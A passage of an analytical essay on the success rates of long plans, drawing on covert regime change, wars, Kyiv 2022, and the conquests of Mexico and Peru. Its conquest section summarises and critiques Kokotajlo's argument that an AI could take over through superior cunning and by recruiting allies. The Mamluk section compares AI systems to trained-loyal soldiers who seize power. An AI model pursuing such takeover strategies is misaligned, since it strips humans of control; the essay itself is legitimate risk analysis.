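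The need to hide the American role undermined several of the plan's other requirements before anyone landed. The CIA first proposed landing near the town of Trinidad, at the foot of the Escambray Mountains, but President John F. Kennedy thought this would look too much like an invasion. The CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, which was quieter, but swamps and about 80 miles of country separated it from the mountains, so the exiles no longer had a realistic escape route. Kennedy then cancelled air strikes due at dawn on the day of the landing, because the first round had drawn attention to the American role. Castro's remaining planes sank ships carrying ammunition and supplies, and his forces defeated the exiles within three days.

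A forecaster who had estimated the odds of each step in the original plan would have had to start again after these changes. The changes were all made for concealment, and they damaged air cover, supply and retreat at the same time, so a forecaster who treated those steps as independent would have underestimated the danger. Once the ships were gone, probably only open American intervention could have saved the landing, and Kennedy would not order it. The wider covert campaign against Castro continued until 1968 and also failed.

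O'Rourke quotes the CIA's review of the operation, which called deniability an "albatross" around the planners' necks. Richard Bissell, the CIA's operations chief, likewise said it was a major error to weaken the operation for a secrecy it could not achieve. Bissell had an interest in blaming the restrictions instead of the plan. Even with more air strikes, 1,400 men would have faced a much larger army. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had recommended going ahead even though he saw only "a marginal probability of success".

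### Were these the hard cases?

One objection to using this record is that great powers act covertly when open force would be too dangerous or too burdensome, so their covert failures may reflect the difficulty of the targets more than the ability of the planners. In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of O'Rourke's book, Jon Lindsay similarly describes covert action as a low-commitment, second-best gamble for states that fear escalation or don't care enough about the goal to use their full strength.

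The planners' own estimates support this. CIA director Allen Dulles gave President Dwight Eisenhower a 20% chance of success in Guatemala, and the operation went ahead and succeeded. A later director, Richard Helms, wrote "One in ten chance perhaps" in his notes from a meeting with President Richard Nixon about Chile. By the threshold rule for coup plotters, a one-in-ten chance is worth taking if the gain from success is more than nine times the loss from failure. Officials who expect to be able to deny a failure will think the loss is small, so they will accept poor odds and fail often, however capable they are.

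The objection is partly right, because hard targets explain much of the low overall success rate. O'Rourke classes 23 of the covert attempts as offensive, meaning they aimed to overthrow military rivals or break up rival alliances, and only three of those succeeded. Of the other 41 attempts, 22 succeeded, or 54%.

In operations in the Western Hemisphere, American armed forces were on average 217 times as large as the target's. O'Rourke classes 18 of the covert attempts there as hegemonic, meaning that they aimed to keep a neighbour politically subordinate, and eight of these still failed. The United States could have invaded most of these countries, and sometimes it did, as in Panama, where an open invasion succeeded after a covert campaign from 1987 to 1989 had failed. O'Rourke finds that leaders generally preferred to act covertly even when they were willing to act openly. In such cases,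 the United States was limited by its wish for secrecy and its dependence on local partners, not by a shortage of power.

Practice does not seem to have helped much either. In the discussion by Rovner and colleagues, Ryan Grauer notes that the first 18 offensive attempts all relied on dissident groups and all failed. In the last decade of the Cold War, the United States launched 16 covert attempts, nine of which again supported dissidents. Six of the 16 succeeded (38%), compared with 19 of the 48 before them (40%).

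The record of offensive attempts is difficult to explain by saying that planners became more skilled but took on harder targets, which could keep the success rate flat, as with coups. Three of the last five offensive attempts succeeded, after 18 failures in a row. Those successes came as the Soviet Union was weakening and cutting its aid to communists abroad, and its decline explains the improvement at least as well as any gain in American skill.

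### What happened after the successes

The United States wanted governments that would keep serving its interests, not just new leaders, and by that standard the record is worse. O'Rourke finds that roughly half of the governments that came to power through these operations later lost it violently, through assassination, war, revolution or a coup. Combined with the 39% success rate, this means that only about one campaign in five produced a government that did not later lose power violently.

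O'Rourke also measured how often a country and the United States threatened or used military force against each other. The chance of such a dispute within ten years was 5.2% for countries whose governments the United States had not tried to change, 5.6% after a successful covert attempt, and 50% after a failed one. Targeted countries were already more likely to clash with the United States. But when O'Rourke compared them with similar countries, failed attempts were still associated with more disputes, and successful attempts did not clearly reduce them.

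Open interventions have had similar results. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023) compiles regime changes around the world over the past two centuries and finds that they made civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely in the target country, and did not make conflict with the intervening state less likely. *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2018) explains that installed leaders must satisfy both their foreign sponsor and their own public. A leader who pleases the sponsor may provoke a revolt at home, while one who pleases the public may turn the sponsor into an enemy again. According to O'Rourke, the only installed leaders willing to serve American interests for long were those who remained heavily dependent on American aid. The parties that the United States backed in France, Italy and Japan caused it far less trouble, probably because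 they had strong support of their own.

Whether the 1953 coup in Iran succeeded depends on the period considered. The Shah returned that year and remained an American ally for about 25 years, which the planners might well have accepted as success. But *The 1953 Coup d'Etat in Iran* argues that the dictatorship that followed the coup contributed greatly to the revolution of 1978–79, which replaced him with a government hostile to the United States.

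## Military campaigns: plans and results

A state that goes to war openly does not have to hide its role, so it can use its full strength and avoid the restrictions that crippled the Bay of Pigs landing. It also has professional planners and often chooses when to attack.

### How often the side that starts a war wins

Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, examined 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They generally treated the state that wanted to overturn the existing order as the initiator, not the state that used force first. Based on first use of force, one of their databases lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War.

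The outcomes come from two standard databases. One uses a looser standard for victory and lists 48 wins for initiators, while the other lists 39. The percentages below are averages across the two databases.

| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 (also in the row above) | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

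Over the whole period initiators won 55% of their wars. Lindley and Schildkraut tried four other ways of coding which state initiated each war, and the decline appears under all of them. Draws account for some of the decline, but among wars with a clear winner the share won by initiators still fell from about 78% before 1901 to about 45% after 1945, though the last figure is based on fewer than twenty wars. The political scientists Wang and Ray, whose results Lindley and Schildkraut quote, looked only at great-power wars and found no similar decline. Initiators won between 52% and 56% of those wars in each of the first three centuries after 1495, 74% in the nineteenth century and 67% in the twentieth.

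Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation now dominates decisions to go to war, but the win rate alone is not enough to show that. By the threshold rule for coup plotters, a government that expects its position to worsen can rationally start a war it will probably lose. Some governments also want something other than victory. Many historians think Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, attacked Israel in October 1973 knowing he could not win militarily, and hoping the war would create international pressure for the return of land lost in 1967. Egypt later recovered the Sinai Peninsula by treaty. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would still have preferred to win, and that nobody believes governments that start wars have come to prefer losing.

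That reply leaves out a selection effect. When both governments can see who would win, the weaker one has good reason to give way, and no war takes place. Wars therefore tend to happen when both sides expect to do well and at least one of them is wrong. If more of the obvious mismatches ended in concessions, the initiators' success rate would fall even if their judgement stayed the same.

Stronger states often failed to win. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won 62% of their 38 wars. Initiators with a smaller advantage did slightly worse than those weaker than their targets. The measure of strength combines troops, military spending, industry, energy use and population, so it leaves out strategy and morale. *Democracy and Victory* (Desch 2002) cites another scholar's finding that the stronger side won nearly 71% of wars between states from 1800 to 1998.

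### Picking winnable wars

Democracies seem to do much better. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, report that democracies have won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. They attribute this partly to soldiers who show more initiative and partly to leaders who start only wars they expect to win. An elected leader who loses a war will probably lose office, while a dictator can often survive defeat, so under the threshold rule the elected leader needs better odds to start a war. Elected leaders may also estimate the odds more accurately, because critics can speak freely and armies promote officers more for merit than for loyalty.

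Desch thinks the type of government hardly matters to who wins a war. When he counted the wars of clearly democratic states again, he found that they won 23 of 28 (82%), excluding three draws. Counting the draws as failures lowers the rate to 74%. He also objects to many of the individual cases. In some, the democracy was far stronger than its enemy, and in others an undemocratic ally supplied most of the winning side's strength. Treating the Second World War as a single democratic victory leaves out the campaign of 1940, in which Germany quickly beat a group of democracies about as powerful as itself.

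Draws also matter because leaders may choose to fight even when they expect a stalemate. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, examines the American escalation in Vietnam, which the original analysis had left out as a draw. Senior officials accurately predicted a costly and protracted stalemate. President Lyndon Johnson went ahead anyway, partly because he believed that withdrawing would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic programme. Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, accepts Vietnam as a possible exception.

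Reiter also concedes that a government may have to plan in secret to surprise its enemy, and that it then loses the open debate that might have exposed a bad plan. Reiter and Stam argue that democracies acting covertly take on doomed ventures much as other states do, which fits the American record of covert regime change.

If Reiter and Stam are right, better judgement raises a government's success rate mainly by keeping it out of wars it would probably lose, much as patience would keep coup plotters from attempts that would probably fail. It helps less when a government has no choice about fighting.

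### Victory on what date?

Most databases, including Reiter and Stam's, define the winner as the side that had better achieved its military goals when the fighting stopped. Reiter defends this rule because scholars can usually agree on who destroyed an army or took a territory, while arguments about long-term benefit quickly become political. But the rule oddly counts both Germany's conquest of France in 1940 and Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1990 as victories, although Iraq held Kuwait for only seven months.

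The American invasion of Iraq shows how much a campaign's apparent success depends on when it is judged. US forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. Reiter recalls that the war still seemed to serve American interests that December, after the capture of Saddam Hussein, but looked like an unmitigated disaster in 2005, when the country was in civil war. In 2010 he thought opinion might turn again if Iraq became stable, reasonably democratic and friendly by about 2014. In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities.

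A stricter test is whether a state got the political result it wanted. *Characteristics of Successful U.S. Military Interventions* (Kavanagh, Frederick and colleagues, 2019), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this test to 145 American interventions between 1898 and 2016. The United States achieved its political objectives about 63% of the time. The rate fell as its objectives became more ambitious, so this is not good evidence that American planners became less able.

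Force may not have produced all the successes counted in the 63% success rate. *Why U.S. Military Interventions Fail and What to Do About It* (Kavanagh and Frederick, 2023) compared conflicts and crises that affected American interests between 1946 and 2018, and concluded that in many cases the United States could probably have reached its goals without intervening.

### What force can do without the target's consent

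The political scientist Patricia Sullivan offers an explanation of why strong states win some wars easily and fail in others against much weaker enemies. She places war aims on a scale according to how much they depend on the target's cooperation. A state can seize territory, or drive out or destroy an army, by brute force, but it needs the target's cooperation to change the target's policies. For example, a government that wants its enemy to stop sheltering rebels must get the enemy to agree to stop and to keep complying.

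According to the University of Georgia's *power play*, Sullivan analysed all 122 wars and interventions after the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. Her model included the war's aim, whether the target was a state, a guerrilla force or a terrorist group, and whether either side had an ally. It classified 80% of the outcomes correctly. It gave the Soviet Union a 7% chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93% chance in the 1991 Gulf War. These wars were already over, and models usually fit past cases better than they predict new ones.

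In a 2008 article summarised by the Scholars Strategy Network, Patricia L. Sullivan found that major powers' interventions succeeded 75% of the time when brute force could achieve the objective, and lasted 15 months on average. When the objective depended on the target's compliance, they achieved their main political objective less than half the time and lasted 36 months on average.

Sullivan's explanation is that strong states enter the second kind of war without knowing how heavy their losses will be. They can count an enemy's tanks beforehand, but the losses they must take to force compliance depend on how much the enemy will endure before giving in, and the enemy may not know that either. The failures probably don't happen just because these wars last longer, since a war that is going badly also tends to drag on.

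A later study by Sullivan and Michael Koch covers 126 cases. According to World Politics Review's *Under the Influence*, great powers nearly always succeeded when they tried to overthrow a government or defend an ally, but less than a third of the time when they tried to impose their politics. Iraq in 2003 involved both kinds of aim, one after the other. Removing Saddam Hussein took three weeks, but creating a stable and friendly Iraq depended on millions of Iraqis who could refuse to cooperate.

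### Friction, and whether strategy is possible

Even when force can achieve an aim, an army has to carry out the plan. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, used the word *friction* for everything that makes real war harder than war on paper. A battalion consists of many individuals, any one of whom can cause a delay. Tired horses, bad roads, fog and fear each set an army back a little, and together they leave it far short of what its commander planned. This is a form of compounding, except that most of the small failures slow the plan down instead of ending it.

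In *The Trouble with Strategy*, Betts (2001) extends the idea from battles to strategy, which Clausewitz said "is very simple, but the simplest thing is difficult". An army can carry out every operation well and still fail if the operations do not lead to the intended political result. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends" and answers ten arguments that no such plan can work reliably.

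Several of the arguments are about knowledge. War depends so much on luck, and its causes interact in such complicated ways, that perhaps nobody can tell a good gamble from a bad one beforehand. Historians who praise a winner's strategy may only be praising the outcome. Other arguments are psychological. Leaders misunderstand their own motives, simplify hard choices, and send threats that people from another culture read differently. The rest concern institutions. Friction makes what troops do differ from what planners intended, military organisations follow their own routines, and democratic politics produces compromises that may work worse than either of the original options, as with the changes to the Bay of Pigs plan.

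Betts accepts much of this but denies that it makes strategy pointless. He argues that disorder in war is a matter of degree and that preparation still improves the odds. He adds that people who reason imperfectly can still compare ends and means, and that simple plans with room for error cope with friction better than intricate ones. Even so, he rates the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy successfully as weak at best.

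Friction is less damaging to a capable planner than it sounds, because the enemy suffers from it too. An army only has to do better than the army it is fighting, so it can win even when its plan goes badly wrong.

### Kyiv, February 2022

Russia's plan to take Kyiv combined strong forces, successful deception and mistaken assumptions about how other people would behave. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues reconstructed the plan in a November 2022 report published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Russia intended to complete the invasion in ten days, then occupy Ukraine and be ready to annex it by August.

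The timetable depended on how Ukrainians would respond. Russian planners expected the government to flee or be captured, the army to lose direction without it, and most of the population to stay passive while collaborators helped run the occupied areas. They expected speed to make all of this more likely, since people who see the capital fall within days have little reason to risk their lives. The opening resembled a coup carried out by an invading army, and Singh's theory of coups relies on the same mechanism.

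The first stage of Russia's plan worked. Russia misled Ukraine about where the main attack would come, and Ukraine left so few troops north of Kyiv that the Russians there outnumbered them by about twelve to one. Then the plan's assumptions failed, roughly in this order.

On 24 February, the first day of the invasion, Russian airborne troops landed by helicopter at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, so that transport aircraft could bring in reinforcements. Ukrainian forces counterattacked and shelled the airport, and the transport aircraft did not land. The next evening, President Volodymyr Zelensky and senior colleagues appeared in a video from central Kyiv, showing that the government had not fled. Russian ground forces reached Hostomel from Belarus, but then stalled in the suburbs and in traffic jams many miles long. Civilians joined volunteer units and reported Russian movements. By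 the end of March, Russia had announced it would scale back operations around Kyiv, and its troops left the region within days.

Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues trace part of the failure to the secrecy behind the initial success. Many units received their orders only hours before the invasion, too late to prepare. The secrecy also kept the plan from people who might have questioned it, which is an acute form of Reiter's dilemma. They consider the lack of any fallback to be the plan's greatest weakness. When the rapid advance failed, the troops around Kyiv stayed in worsening positions while Ukraine mobilised.

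An invented example shows why skill in execution could not have made up for misjudging how Ukrainians would respond. Suppose the plan has ten steps, all of which depend on whether Ukrainians stay passive. Each step has a 95% chance of success if they do but only 50% if they resist, and the true chance that they stay passive is 40%. The plan then succeeds about 24% of the time, almost always because Ukrainians stayed passive. Flawless execution when they stay passive would raise the figure only to about 40%. A planner who wrongly put the chance of passivity at 90% would expect the original plan to work 54% of the time.

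A better planner might have seen the mistake and called off the invasion, or brought enough troops and supplies for a long war. Russia had the resources to recover from its failure, despite heavy losses. It shifted its effort to eastern Ukraine, made gains there during the summer, and still held nearly a fifth of the country at the end of 2022. The original plan could no longer work by then, but no one could judge until much later how much of the goal Russia could reach by other means.

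### Operation Spider's Web, June 2025

Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web also took a long time to prepare, and most of it worked. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the border, with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia. Zelensky said the operation had taken a little over eighteen months. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 had been hit and about 10 destroyed. Even the lower estimate was a serious loss, because Russia no longer builds some of the bombers involved.

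Ukraine had a narrow aim, to hit parked bombers, and could achieve it by force without any Russian official, soldier or civilian changing sides. Few people needed to know the purpose of the operation, and some who helped to move the equipment reportedly did not know what they were carrying. The operation had to stay secret only until the attack began, after which Russia had very little time to respond. Russia's attack on Kyiv, by contrast, depended on Ukraine behaving as predicted for ten days.

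The parts of the final attack were also less dependent on one another. Ukraine struck four bases, and an attempt on a fifth failed without affecting the others. If five attacks each have an independent 80% chance of success, all five succeed only 33% of the time, but at least three succeed 94% of the time. During the months of preparation, however, a single informer could have ended the whole operation.

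This success is weak evidence of how often such operations work, because Ukraine had good reason to publicise it, whereas a government whose secret operation fails in its tenth month will usually say nothing. The operation's political effect was limited. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul the next day and agreed to exchange prisoners, but not to stop fighting.

### Do better commanders win more?

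If planning ability matters in war, some generals should win more often than their armies' strength would predict. In 2017, the data analyst Ethan Arsht tried to measure this with a method from baseball that estimates how many more games a team wins with a particular player than with an ordinary replacement. He took 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia, estimated each side's chance of winning from the size of the armies, and credited generals who did better than that.

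Napoleon had the highest score, more than twice that of Julius Caesar, who came second. He won 38 of his 43 battles in the data, often while outnumbered. Most generals fought too few battles for anyone to distinguish skill from luck.

The ranking has serious weaknesses. The score adds up over a career, so it rewards generals who fought often. Wikipedia's coverage favours famous battles and men. Troop numbers leave out training, weapons, terrain and subordinates, so a general with an excellent army gets credit for its quality. Generals who can choose when to fight will also look better than those who have to defend whatever the enemy attacks. Still, Napoleon's record is hard to explain by these problems alone, and it is reasonable to believe he was much better at winning battles than his opponents.

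Napoleon still lost his wars in the end. A general who wins 88% of his battles has only about a 53% chance of winning five in a row. In 1812 Napoleon fought his way to Moscow and occupied it, but he needed Tsar Alexander I's agreement to make peace. He waited there for about five weeks, expecting Alexander to agree. Alexander did not reply to his peace offers, and the French army largely disintegrated on the retreat.

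Napoleon's enemies also learned to counter him. In 1813 Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden agreed on the Trachenberg Plan, under which their armies would retreat when Napoleon himself advanced and attack the forces led by his marshals instead. The plan did not require a general as good as Napoleon, because he could command in only one place at a time. The allies beat his subordinates in several battles that summer and autumn, then brought their armies together at Leipzig in October and defeated him as well.

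## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

Napoleon lost because his enemies combined against him. When small parties of Spaniards attacked the two largest empires in the Americas, in 1519 and 1532, many of the empires' enemies joined the Spaniards instead. These conquests are probably the best historical evidence that a few people with a moderate advantage can win against enormous odds.

### Kokotajlo's argument

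In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used the conquests to argue against the common assumption that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, could raise. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within a few years, against states whose technology was much closer to his own.

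Kokotajlo attributes much of the conquerors' success to technology, but not all of it. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. Exceptional talent is an unlikely explanation, since three exceptionally talented commanders would have had to come from one small part of Europe at the same time. Kokotajlo concludes that experience made the conquerors better at strategy and diplomacy. Spain and Portugal had spent decades subduing unfamiliar peoples, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never met invaders from overseas.

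Some military historians think the technological advantage was much larger than Kokotajlo allows. Horses, steel and disciplined close formations had long been used in Europe and Asia but were new to the Americas, and these historians think almost any Eurasian army would have had an overwhelming advantage once it arrived.

Kokotajlo infers that an AI might take over without any revolutionary weapon if its advantage in cunning over its opponents were about as large as Cortés's was over his. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. The conqueror has to become the ruler whom people expect others to obey, much as coup plotters must in Singh's theory.

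Kokotajlo concedes that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for it. This is the weakest part of the argument. The Spaniards were helped largely by knowing how people had reacted in earlier conquests, which they could not have worked out by thinking harder. An AI could learn a great deal of this kind from written history, but so could its opponents, who, unlike Moctezuma, would have read about Cortés.

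### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 with about 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon. The governor of Cuba had authorised him to explore and trade, not to conquer. On the Mexican coast, Cortés's men founded a town, whose council declared itself independent of the governor and sent agents to Spain to seek the king's approval. Kicza (1992), in *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion*, shows that expeditions normally disowned their sponsors in this way once they had found a rich territory, so the move was less of an improvisation than it looks.

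Cortés was lucky with interpreters. He picked up a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya, and was then given an enslaved woman, Malintzin, who spoke Maya and the Aztecs' language. Together they let him negotiate with almost everyone he met.

Cortés hoped to find allies in Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans attacked him instead. After about two weeks of fighting, their leaders decided that the Spaniards would be more useful as allies than as enemies. They could probably have destroyed him if they had kept fighting.

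In November 1519 the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés in Tenochtitlan as a guest. By his own account, Cortés took Moctezuma prisoner about a week later and ruled through him for the next six months. Kicza notes that capturing a local ruler and governing through him had been the standard Spanish method since the conquest of the Canary Islands, so the capture was also planned, or at least routine. The extent of Cortés's control over the empire in those months is uncertain, because conquerors wrote their reports to win rewards from the king.

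The plan collapsed in the spring of 1520. The governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with about 900 men to arrest Cortés. Cortés left a small garrison in the capital and hurried to the coast, where, though heavily outnumbered, he captured Narváez in a night attack and persuaded most of his men to change sides. While he was away, the garrison massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés returned and was soon under siege. Moctezuma died, and on the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled along a causeway, losing hundreds of their own men and even more of their allies.

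The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, whose leaders had to decide whether to shelter them. The Aztecs sent envoys proposing an alliance against the Spaniards, and some Tlaxcalans favoured it. If those Tlaxcalans had prevailed, the conquest would probably have ended there.

Smallpox, which somebody in Narváez's party had probably brought from Cuba, reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, and when allied lords died, Cortés could sometimes influence who replaced them.

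The final campaign followed a plan more closely. Cortés spent months winning over or subduing the cities around the lake in which Tenochtitlan stood, while a shipbuilder in his party oversaw the building of 13 small warships. The ships let him cut off the city's food and protect the causeways. The siege began in late May 1521, and the city fell on 13 August.

Cortés achieved his goal after his original plan failed, as the CIA did in Iran. Nobody estimating his chances step by step in 1519 would have included Narváez's arrival, yet it gave Cortés hundreds more soldiers, drew him away from the capital at the worst moment and probably brought the epidemic.

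### Peru, 1532

Pizarro started with more information. According to *predictions questions about conquistadors*, in which Kokotajlo tested earlier guesses against a long history of both conquests, Pizarro had talked to Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Pizarro had also failed before. He had made two earlier voyages down the Pacific coast since 1524, and on one of them he and his men nearly starved.

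Pizarro also arrived at an unusually good moment. An epidemic, probably smallpox spreading ahead of the Spaniards, had killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years earlier. Two of the emperor's other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won. In November 1532 Atahualpa came to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed, and left his army outside. The Spaniards ambushed the procession and seized him. His generals held back while he was a prisoner. He paid an enormous ransom, but the Spaniards executed him the next year. Huáscar's supporters then helped Pizarro take the capital, Cuzco.

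Holding Peru was harder. The Spaniards installed another Inca prince, Manco, as a figurehead, but he rebelled in 1536 and besieged them in Cuzco for about a year. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. The conquerors also fought one another, and rivals murdered Pizarro in 1541.

### Who did the fighting

*Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (Restall, 2003) argues that black and native allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Many historians now agree. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books on the conquest and calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. In one of them, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war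 among Mesoamerican peoples, who used the Spaniards for their own political ends.

Kokotajlo accepts the numbers and puts native allies at 98% of Cortés's army. About 900 Spaniards took part in the siege, which implies a total force of about 45,000. This supports the view of the conquest as diplomacy, but it also makes the victory much less surprising, since a coalition of that size could plausibly take a starving city. It is harder to explain why the Spaniards, rather than the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling Mexico.

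The Spaniards stayed in power partly because ships kept bringing them men, horses and gunpowder, while epidemics kept killing the people who might have driven them out. The Spaniards' allies were also divided, and many wanted only to be rid of the Aztecs. Tlaxcala kept special privileges under Spanish rule, so it had less reason to rebel. Other allies did rebel. Dyck notes that the Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala first helped the invaders and later rose against them twice.

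Restall also argues that the conquest was incomplete at the end of the sixteenth century. Kokotajlo replies that the point that matters is when the losing side no longer has a realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if full control takes another century. This is the right test for a takeover attempt, but it is hard to apply because people at the time could not have known when that point had passed.

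### How much smallpox mattered

Kokotajlo's article originally said little about disease, and critics objected. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that epidemics had destroyed the American empires and that Spanish technology and cunning mattered much less. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, a force that had seemed 10,000 times too small would still have been 1,000 times too small. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine tenths of its people loses its chain of command and can hardly function.

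Kokotajlo then added the caveat that small forces can win such victories "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three long histories, Kokotajlo withdrew the caveat and said the original claims were correct.

The timing of the smallpox epidemic partly supports the withdrawal. Cortés had won over Tlaxcala, entered Tenochtitlan and taken Moctezuma prisoner before smallpox arrived, and the disease then struck both sides. Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox at more than 10%, and possibly more than 50%. But the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of the city by the time the disease arrived, so Cortés's early successes do not show that he could have retaken it from a healthy population.

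Withdrawing the caveat is harder to justify for Peru. Without the epidemic there would probably have been no civil war, and Pizarro would have met a united empire. Kokotajlo points out that civil wars are common enough without epidemics. But the invader would then need to find a divided society or wait for one, so the caveat seems worth keeping.

### The expeditions that failed

Drawing lessons from famous victories can also introduce selection bias. In 1527 Narváez, who had lost to Cortés seven years before, left Spain with five ships and 600 people to explore and settle Florida, according to Citizendium's *Spanish Florida*. Desertions and a hurricane reduced the party before it arrived. In 1528 Narváez marched about 300 men inland in search of gold and lost contact with his ships. The men found no gold, and hunger, sickness and attacks by local people drove them back to the coast, where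 they ate their horses and built rafts. Most of those on the rafts drowned or died after being wrecked along the coast. Four survivors of the march reached Spanish settlements in Mexico in 1536.

Narváez had helped to conquer Cuba, so he had the kind of experience that Kokotajlo credits for Cortés's success. But he did not have an empire with a ruler to capture and resentful subjects to recruit. A Spanish expedition to the Río de la Plata in the 1530s fared almost as badly. Kicza reports that most of its members, including their leader, Pedro de Mendoza, died within a year. The survivors recovered only when they reached the Guaraní, who wanted allies against their neighbours. Kicza also finds that expeditions tended to split into rival factions when they had little success, whereas Cortés's victories brought him followers.

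Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. There seems to be no full count, but the failures in Florida alone fall within that range. The University of West Florida's *The Tristán de Luna Expedition, 1559-1561* lists six Spanish ventures there between 1521 and 1561, and *The Western Invasion* adds three more between 1560 and 1563. None of the nine left a lasting settlement, though not all were trying to. Spain founded one that lasted at St Augustine in 1565.

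Many failures are also little known. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, who had commanded the garrison in Tenochtitlan, led an expedition to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of his people froze to death crossing the Andes, and he found that a rival Spaniard had got there first. Dyck notes that most histories of the conquest of Peru mention the expedition only in passing.

If thirty expeditions each had an independent 10% chance of a spectacular success, at least two would succeed about 82% of the time. Two famous conquests are therefore compatible with poor odds for each attempt. Kokotajlo's best reply is that most of the failed expeditions never found an empire to conquer, and that the Spaniards beat both of the great empires they did find. This is a fair point about the reference class, but it leaves only two cases, and Pizarro copied Cortés. Even with a one in three chance each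 time, both would have succeeded one time in nine. The conquests are good evidence that such a victory is possible, which is all Kokotajlo claims, but we can infer little from them about how often to expect one.

### Egypt, 1250

Outsiders like Cortés had to gain a position inside the society they meant to rule, but the Mamluks of Egypt already had one. Muslim rulers bought these slave soldiers as boys, mostly from Turkic peoples, and trained them for years before freeing them. Rulers thought them safer than relatives or tribal allies because the Mamluks had no family connections in the country. Their land grants returned to the state when they died, and their sons could not become Mamluks.

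Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who distrusted his own relatives, built up an elite Mamluk regiment. He died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was invading Egypt. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death and ran the state with senior commanders. The Mamluks played a leading part in defeating the crusaders. When the sultan's son Turanshah arrived to take the throne, he began replacing his father's men with his own. The Mamluks killed Turanshah on 2 May 1250.

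There is little sign that the Mamluks followed a long plan. They were loyal for years and struck when they expected to lose their positions, like the general in the earlier example who learns that a purge is coming. They needed far fewer uncertain steps than Cortés did, because they already commanded the best troops in the country and worked closely with the people running the government. Elite officers have the same advantage in modern coups. The Mamluks also kept an appearance of continuity, first by making Shajar al-Durr ruler and soon afterwards by naming a child of the old dynasty as sultan.

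Some writers on AI compare the Mamluks to AI systems that people train to be loyal and then entrust with important work. The old safeguards prevented most Mamluks from founding dynasties, and the 47 sultans who followed reigned for an average of less than six years. But the Mamluks now controlled the buying and training of new recruits, and as a group they ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

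## Megaprojects: plans without an enemy

The planners in the cases so far all had people trying to stop them. Builders of railways and power stations need ministries, banks, contractors and landowners to cooperate, and may face protests and lawsuits, but hardly anyone wants to destroy the finished work. If their plans also go wrong, opposition cannot be the only thing that makes long plans unreliable.

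*Megaprojects* are ventures that typically cost a billion dollars or more and take many years. The best-known data on how big projects turn out come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of project management at Oxford. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, his database has more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, and 91.5% of them ran over budget, over schedule or both. Dan Gardner, a journalist who wrote a book with Flyvbjerg, told Mind Tools (2023) that just under half of the projects kept to their budgets, 8.5% also finished on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives almost the same figures (50%, 8% and 0.5%) from a larger version of the data.

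### How Flyvbjerg measures overruns

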